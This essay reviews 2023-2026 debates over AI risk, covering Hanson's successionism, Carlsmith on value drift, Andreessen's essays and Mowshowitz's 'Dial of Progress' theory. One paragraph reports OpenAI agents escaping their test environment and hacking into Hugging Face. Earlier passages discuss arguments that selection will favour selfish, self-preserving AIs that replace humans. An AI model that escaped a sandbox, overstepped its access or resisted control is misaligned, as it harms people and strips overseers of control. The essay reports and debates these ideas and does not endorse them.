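In the fourteenth roundup, Mowshowitz mocked the idea that people should be loyal to natural selection instead of to humans. He called Hanson's case "remarkably anti-persuasive". He predicted that the better people understood it and the more they believed Hanson's forecasts, the more strongly they would favor "exactly the policies he most objects to".

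Hanson's argument could be sound even if Mowshowitz was right that it would repel people. Hanson largely agreed with that prediction. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he wrote that plausible, detailed descriptions of the future make people deeply uncomfortable, and that most would probably have voted against most past changes had they understood what was coming. He concluded that such revulsion is a bad guide because it would have stopped progress. Mowshowitz did not answer this. His remark works better as political advice, since Hanson is unwise to keep describing the future if progress depends on the public not seeing it too clearly.

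A week later they disagreed about an argument that Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had made in *Time*. Hendrycks had argued that evolutionary pressure would make AIs hard to control, favor selfish behavior and instill habits of self-preservation. Hanson replied that evolution had designed everything on Earth, so the fact that it might also apply to AI was an odd reason to fear AI in particular. In *AI #15*, Mowshowitz restated Hendrycks's point more simply, saying that anyone less fit than a newcomer should beware of it. He wrote that the problem with letting evolution run was "a distinct lack of humans", and that Hanson was fine with this but he and Hendrycks were not.

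Evolution did produce everything people value, but it also wiped out most of the species that have ever lived, so a species about to meet a fitter one should not take comfort from evolution's record. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, recommended designing AIs' motivations carefully, constraining their actions and building institutions that encourage cooperation, not stopping all change. These remedies may fail, but they are an alternative to both options in Hanson's fourth step.

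Later in June, Mowshowitz wrote that he would count the future Hanson expected as human extinction, since machines that mostly did not share human values would replace biological humans. Hanson could agree to call it extinction and still ask what is so bad about it. To answer him, Mowshowitz needs a further premise, that the survival of humans matters in itself and not only the survival of some civilization that humans started. In these replies he treated that premise as obvious and did not defend it.

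### Slow drift and fast replacement

How much Mowshowitz needs that premise depends on how the replacement happens. Suppose each human generation keeps 90% of its parents' values, by some measure. After twenty generations, or about 500 years, only 12% of the original values remain. The change comes through ordinary upbringing, argument and death from old age, without anyone being killed or robbed.

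Now suppose that AIs with the same 12% overlap take over within thirty years. That is within the normal lifespan of someone who is twenty at the start, and they may lose their livelihood, their political voice and possibly their life. The two histories would be equally bad if only the final values mattered, but people can object to the fast one without prejudice against metal minds, because it is wrong to impoverish or kill people who are already alive.

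Hanson's partial answer is that if change speeds up fiftyfold, 500 years of human drift takes only ten years, and biological descendants might also turn on their elders. He hoped that obsolete humans could retire and live off their investments, but he admitted that this was "far from assured" in so fast a world. His comparison therefore gives people a reason to fear very fast change of any kind, but little reason to worry less about AI.

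In a third history, people freely choose to have fewer children over those 500 years, while AIs gradually take over their work, until the last humans die contentedly. Nobody wrongs anyone, so Mowshowitz would have to say what the world has lost. He could answer that AIs may not be conscious, or borrow one reader's reply to Hanson that any culture our biological descendants invent will stay within the range of human emotions, while digital minds have no such limit by default. Both answers are reasonable, but they depend on what AIs will be like, so neither justifies preferring humans to AIs that do feel and love. Mowshowitz did not expect humans to die out so gently, but Hanson's charge of prejudice is hardest to answer in this case.

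### The ancient Greeks

Carlsmith took that charge more seriously than Mowshowitz had. He noted that Yudkowsky and others like him generally care about the welfare of digital minds, whatever those minds are made of, and that some differences justify fear, as when a neighbor likes to murder people. But he thought Hanson had raised an uncomfortable point about how far human values might change even without AI.

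Carlsmith considered whether we should be glad that the ancient Greeks did not make us share their values. He replied that we are of course glad, but that almost anyone is glad of the process that gave them their values, and future beings who wanted to maximize suffering would be too. He proposed asking whether the Greeks themselves would approve after careful reflection. If someone could have convinced Aristotle that slavery is wrong, then Aristotle would have been wrong by his own standards to prevent its abolition.

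Hanson cannot easily use this defense of change, because he denies that reason has had much influence on how values change. If he is right, people may find their descendants' values horrifying even after full reflection. That gives anyone who cares how the future goes a reason to exert more control over it, which is the opposite of what Hanson recommends.

This is a better objection than Mowshowitz's, because it shows that Hanson's conclusion does not follow even if his forecast is right. Carlsmith was still uneasy about controlling the values of future people, and thought people working on AI alignment should be too. He did not think choosing which minds will exist amounts to brainwashing them, but he admitted that current AI training comes closer to it, because it does not create a mind from scratch.

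### Hanson's later views

Hanson still expects AIs to take over. In Info-Tech's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, an interview from about 2026, he said that new forms of life and society come to dominate in the long run, as farming replaced foraging and industry replaced farming. He advised people to join the new world as best they can. He cared little whether the future shared his values, so long as it was large and full of lives about as content or meaningful as most human lives have been. By that standard, a future full of unfeeling machines would be a failure.

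In *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson adds that ancestors have usually sacrificed a great deal for descendants who eventually became strong enough to win most conflicts with them. But those descendants were all human children, and most grew up attached to their parents.

Views like Hanson's are now called "successionism." Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes a definition from Vox: successionists think AIs could become our moral superiors and should inherit the world even if humans go extinct. Hanson fits this only loosely, because his argument rests on AIs being our descendants and does not require them to be morally better. Torres objects to the label because it hides how many people in Silicon Valley want to replace our species with posthumans who are transformed versions of themselves.

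Hanson's main worry has moved from regulation to culture. In October 2026, he was blogging mostly about changing morals and "cultural drift". The subtitle of the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift* quotes him as saying that cultural evolution is humanity's superpower "and we broke it". *Considerations on Cultural Drift* reproduces a passage in which he wrote that he now sees his own culture as broken and feels "betrayed and adrift".

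This is in tension with Hanson's 2023 advice to accept that descendants will have different values. He can reconcile the two by saying that he objects only to changes that leave a civilization less able to survive. According to The Trajectory, a podcast that interviewed him about posthuman successors, he warns that the present world order is likely to collapse and give way to a more adaptive one. But with that argument he too judges cultural change by what survives it, so he has less reason to call it prejudice when Mowshowitz asks whether humans will survive.

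## Marc Andreessen's two essays and the theory of a single dial of progress

While Cowen and Hanson argued mainly about the future, Andreessen argued at least as much about the people who feared it. Mowshowitz began to answer Andreessen's arguments point by point, gave up, and instead wrote a theory of why Andreessen and Cowen argued as they did.

Andreessen published his 7,000-word essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) on 6 June, a week after the Statement on AI Risk. He wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington, according to Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*. He was therefore trying to influence politics as well as describe AI, which fits the motive Mowshowitz later ascribed to him.

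### What Andreessen promised

Andreessen began by observing that intelligent people tend to have better health, higher incomes and better judgment. He predicted that AI would add to everyone's intelligence. Every child would have an endlessly patient tutor, and every scientist, doctor and artist a capable collaborator. Productivity and wages would rise quickly. Even wars would kill fewer people, because commanders would have better advice and make fewer terrible decisions under pressure.

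The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, objected that governments at war often want to kill a lot of people, and good advice would help them do it. The same objection applies to the rest of the list, because intelligence helps people achieve their aims, and more of it improves the world only if those aims are good.

Andreessen then considered five fears about AI and accepted only one, that it will help bad people do bad things. He rejected the fears that it will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful output, take all the jobs, or cause crippling inequality.

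Andreessen relied on textbook economics for his argument about jobs. A machine lets a firm produce more with less work, so prices fall. Customers spend the money they save on other things, and firms hire people to supply them. Workers with better tools are also worth more to employers, who compete for them by raising pay. This describes most past machines well, but Andreessen applied it even to AI that could replace all human labor. Such an AI could fill the new jobs too. If it did them for less than a person needs to live on, demand could keep growing while wages collapsed.

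Andreessen dismissed the fear that AI would worsen inequality, arguing that companies earn the most by selling to everyone, as Tesla did when it moved from an expensive sports car to cheaper models. That is a good reason to expect wide access to AI, but people also need an income to buy things.

Andreessen wanted governments to respond to misuse by enforcing existing laws against hacking and bioweapons, banning new bad uses as they appeared, and using AI for defense. He thought stopping AI itself would require a totalitarian world government, because AI is only "math and code" and anyone can learn to build it. But the most capable models also require huge data centers, which governments can find and count much more easily than they can find code.

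Andreessen's greatest fear was that China would win the AI race. He wrote that the Chinese Communist Party wanted AI to control its population and meant to spread that system abroad, and he borrowed Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy, "We win, they lose." Like Cowen's argument about China, this gives America a reason to hurry but doesn't make the technology any safer.

### Goals without life

Andreessen called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". He argued that animals evolved to fight for survival, whereas AI is code that people build, own and control. In his view, AI has no goals because it isn't alive, and it won't come alive any more than a toaster will.

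A chess program isn't alive either, but it will still take an opponent's queen if that helps it win. Mowshowitz's default argument assumes only a system that picks actions for their results, whether or not it wants anything as an animal does. Andreessen undercut his own reassurance later in the essay, where he wrote that AI would probably become "the control layer for everything in the world". If he was right, a great deal depends on whether people can reliably control AI, and he had assumed that they can.

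Andreessen also asked what would falsify the worriers' hypothesis, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. These were fair questions, but they already had a partial answer. A paper Mowshowitz had covered a week earlier proposed testing models for dangerous abilities.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a reply that addressed Andreessen's arguments. Andreessen claimed that people control AI because they build and own it. Patel answered that the people who built Chernobyl did not want it to melt down. Good intentions and ownership do not prevent accidents, and Patel thought an AI accident could involve something more powerful than any human. He also argued that much of the harm from a Chinese lead in AI would come from developers who gave no thought to alignment. If so, an American company that neglects alignment to win gives up much of the reason for winning.

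Patel's readers raised objections that Andreessen had not. One thought China had more reason than the West to solve alignment, because its government will not tolerate AI that departs from the party line. Another compared fear of AI to fear that a laser might eat through the Earth's core. They argued that viruses and nuclear bombs demonstrably set off processes that can run out of control, while nobody had shown this for a statistical model. This objection is weaker now than it was in 2023. The OpenAI agents that escaped their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face were not alive, yet they pursued a task in ways their owners had not chosen. After that incident, a toaster is no longer a useful comparison for AI, though the incident does not show that AI would kill anyone.

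### Baptists, bootleggers and Bulverism

Andreessen modeled his account of people worried about AI on an economists' story about Prohibition. Baptists supported the ban because they sincerely thought alcohol was ruining society, while bootleggers profited from Prohibition. In his version, the Baptists believe that AI threatens humanity, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want rules that keep out smaller competitors. He added that AI safety researchers "are paid to be doomers", that some AI developers exaggerate the danger to make their work seem important, and that the AI risk movement had become an apocalyptic cult.

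Andreessen wrote that it wasn't enough to impugn motives and that he would consider the arguments on their merits. He did so for a few paragraphs, then went back to motives. The venture firm Point Nine complained in its reply, *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, that he psychoanalyzed people instead of addressing their concerns. In *AI #15*, Mowshowitz passed on the word "Bulverism", which Paul Crowley had supplied to the journalist Matthew Yglesias. It is C. S. Lewis's name for answering an argument by speculating about why the other person makes it.

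Bulverism is a mistake because people with bad motives can be right. A fire inspector paid by the visit may still have found dangerous wiring. If motives settled the question, they would also count against Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies. He proudly wrote about those investments at the end of the essay.

His point about bootleggers works better as a warning about regulation. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis, partly to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and Andreessen observed that those banks were now much larger. Even if AI is as dangerous as the Baptists think, large companies may still shape the rules to suit themselves.

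### The dial

Cowen had criticized the Statement on AI Risk in a post of his own. In his EconTalk interview in May, Cowen had already called the risk "far from certain", by the show's summary. Mowshowitz found both men's posts so poorly argued that he looked for an explanation instead of publishing his replies. Later in June he published his theory, the Dial of Progress. He suggested that Cowen, Andreessen and people like them reason roughly as follows:

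1. Society's restrictions on AI, energy, housing and everything else amount to a single setting, like a dial.
2. If people turn the dial down, civilization stagnates and eventually dies. If they turn it up, civilization prospers.
3. Ideally, people would turn it up almost everywhere and make a narrow exception for anything that could kill everyone.
4. Public debate is too crude for such an exception. Asking for one turns the whole dial down, and the resulting rules favor insiders and hamper useful products without preventing the disaster.
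5. Every public warning is therefore a vote against progress, and its opponents should use whatever rhetoric works, whether or not each point is accurate.
6. Anyone who wants to reduce extinction risk should work quietly with experts and officials.

His best evidence was a Twitter exchange from 31 March 2020. Cowen had described the Netherlands, which had a weak lockdown, as following Hanson's approach to Covid. Hanson objected that he had proposed letting small groups choose to be infected and then isolating them. Cowen corrected the article but insisted that in practice the proposal would have the same result, because "only a very blunt set of messages can be sent". Hanson asked whether merely allowing this would lead governments to let the virus spread unchecked, and Cowen said yes.

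The exchange shows that Cowen believed something like the fourth step, at least about Covid, but not that he believed the fifth. A person can think that politics flattens every message and still say only what he thinks is true, as Cowen apparently did with Hanson.

Covid also provides evidence against the dial. Mowshowitz acknowledged that advice about masks, surfaces and outdoor meetings became more sensible over time, and he credited people who had insisted on such details. One reader argued that officials had caused much of the crudeness. In this reader's account, officials said masks did not work when they meant that hospitals needed the limited supply first, then said masks did work without admitting how incomplete the evidence was. The reader called the single dial a story people tell themselves to feel clever about "dumb shouty things". If officials never offer the public a careful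 message, there is little evidence that the public would ignore one.

### Why Mowshowitz would still turn it up

Mowshowitz thought the theory incomplete but partly true. He said that if he controlled such a dial he would turn it "as high as it can go", even though this would also speed up AI, which might kill everyone. He argued that people in a prosperous society would have more room to think and more of a future to protect, so they would make better decisions about AI. Optimists who saw progress elsewhere would also have less reason to risk everything on AI.

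This is a surprising bet for someone who put the probability of doom at 50%. His reasons support faster progress in everything except AI, but if progress has a single dial, turning it up would also speed up AI, perhaps before society became any wiser. He offered no evidence that richer societies handle dangerous technology more carefully. One reader thought even a believer in the dial should make an exception for AI, since advanced AI was coming within a decade or two anyway and a short delay might make it safer.

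In August Mowshowitz discussed the theory on EconTalk, the podcast where Cowen had appeared in May. The description of the episode, *Zvi Mowshowitz on AI and the Dial of Progress* (2023), attributes the shallowness of the debate to an assumption that people must be either for technological progress or against it. This claim is milder than the one he made in June, because people can sincerely accept a false choice without using bad arguments on purpose.

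### The trades

Mowshowitz hoped that if both sides admitted what was going on, they could bargain. He proposed four trades:

- Both sides would stop posturing and investigate how far the single dial exists, and what would actually improve humanity's chances.
- The worried would concentrate on persuading AI companies and officials outside the mainstream debate, and the optimists would support them there.
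- The worried would ask less for a slowdown and more for work on solutions. Hinton had suggested that each dollar spent on making AI more capable should be matched by one spent on keeping it from killing people.
- The worried would campaign harder for housing, energy, immigration and science, and the optimists would shift their attention to those fields too. An optimist who was tired of discussing extinction could politely decline to, instead of attacking people who did.

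Mowshowitz was already doing his part of the last trade. But nobody could accept any of these trades on behalf of a whole side, and the second has a serious drawback, because it would leave a decision about everyone's survival mostly to insiders. One reader described the reasoning behind the dial as "just good old manipulation", a way to push people toward a future they would reject if asked, and the second trade would repeat that fault, though with better intentions.

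### Was the theory right about them?

Mowshowitz cited no statement in which either Cowen or Andreessen said he was arguing tactically. Andreessen did openly hold the political half of the theory, that narrow exceptions never stay narrow. He wrote that bootleggers exploit Baptists "even when the Baptists are right", and that once a framework for restricting speech exists, pressure groups will demand more and more censorship. Since he said this plainly, he had no need to hide it behind arguments he didn't believe. He also didn't hint that he privately wanted an exception for extinction.

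Cowen fits the theory better, because he supported alignment research while attacking public warnings. Yet he had announced that support on his own blog, and in 2026 he signed a public call for guardrails. In 2024 he interviewed Andreessen on stage at an event run by Andreessen's firm. According to Conversations with Tyler's *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism*, they discussed the best and worst parts of President Biden's AI directive. If they had thought the public could only hear "more progress" or "less progress", they would have had little reason to discuss both the good and bad parts of a regulation in front of an audience.

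Mowshowitz came close to Bulverism himself when he explained his opponents' strategy. He was kinder than Andreessen, since he credited his opponents with a good motive and asked them to correct him. He didn't treat their motives as evidence that AI is dangerous. But his theory assumes that their arguments are bad, and he had deleted the replies in which he tried to show this. The deletion matters less for Cowen, whose March post he had already answered almost line by line. Readers who wanted to know why Andreessen was wrong had to read someone like Patel. The theory is also hard to refute, because someone who argues for effect would deny it as firmly as someone sincere.

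### The manifesto

Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on 16 October 2023. Most of it is a series of statements beginning "We believe", praising markets, growth and abundant energy. On AI he went further than in June, writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that preventing AI that would have saved those lives is "a form of murder".

This leaves out the size of the extinction risk. About 60 million of the world's roughly eight billion people die each year. Suppose, very generously to Andreessen, that delaying AI by a year would cause all of those deaths. They amount to 0.75% of humanity, so the delay would still save lives on average if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Andreessen could reply that no delay would reduce the risk by that much, but he would have to estimate the risk to say so.

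Andreessen then named his enemies, describing a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" under names including "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He first said the enemies were bad ideas, not bad people, but near the end of the list he returned to Bulverism by saying that the people who held these ideas suffered from resentment, bitterness and rage.

Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argued that Andreessen would have made a powerful case if he had stopped after describing the lives AI could save. A commentator in Fortune (2023) who also wanted abundance replied that risk management and ethics could help society choose how to reach it. The commentator also found Andreessen's claim that his philosophy was "not a political philosophy" implausible.

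Andreessen's list of enemies is the best evidence in either essay that he sees progress as a single dial. Extinction from AI, corporate sustainability targets and opposition to economic growth are very different concerns, but he treated them all as attacks on technology and life. The list doesn't support the rest of Mowshowitz's theory, which was that the optimists would ideally make a careful exception for extinction but had given up on it for political reasons. Andreessen showed no regret about losing such an exception. The simpler explanation is that he sincerely sees one dial and wants it turned up, in which case he has few private worries for a bargain to appeal to.

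### Andreessen's firm in politics

Andreessen has changed his mind very little. In *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026), he still expected AI's long-term effects to be overwhelmingly positive and described it as more an aid to human thought than a replacement for it. A month later, in *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), he said many of the biggest barriers to progress were institutional, including regulation and limits on infrastructure. Mowshowitz would agree about power lines and housing, so the two men still share the common ground on which he had hoped to base a trade.

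In 2025 Andreessen Horowitz gave $50 million to Leading the Future, a new super PAC focused on AI. A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave another $50 million. Mowshowitz had written in 2023 that believers in the dial were losing elsewhere and had turned to AI as their last hope. The firm's donation fits that account, but it also fits an ordinary business motive, since the firm owns stakes in AI companies. A company that pays to shape the rules of its industry looks more like a bootlegger than a Baptist by Andreessen's own definition.

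Mowshowitz later criticized how Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), wanted to regulate AI. In *AI #132 Part 2* (2025), he answered the argument that AI's future is too uncertain for comprehensive rules. He agreed that this was a good objection to rules about particular uses, but pointed out that such rules are "exactly the approach a16z and other similar folks advocate". Andreessen had recommended them in June 2023, when he proposed banning each bad use of AI as people identified it.

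Rules of this kind have the advantage of punishing only people who do harm and leaving developers free to build. But they can burden useful products in medicine or education, the everyday benefits Mowshowitz wanted to protect, and they do little about a system that acts in ways nobody intended. He wanted governments to guard against that possibility in the most powerful models and mostly leave ordinary uses alone. This is the narrow exception in the third step of the dial, and he was still publicly asking for it in 2025.
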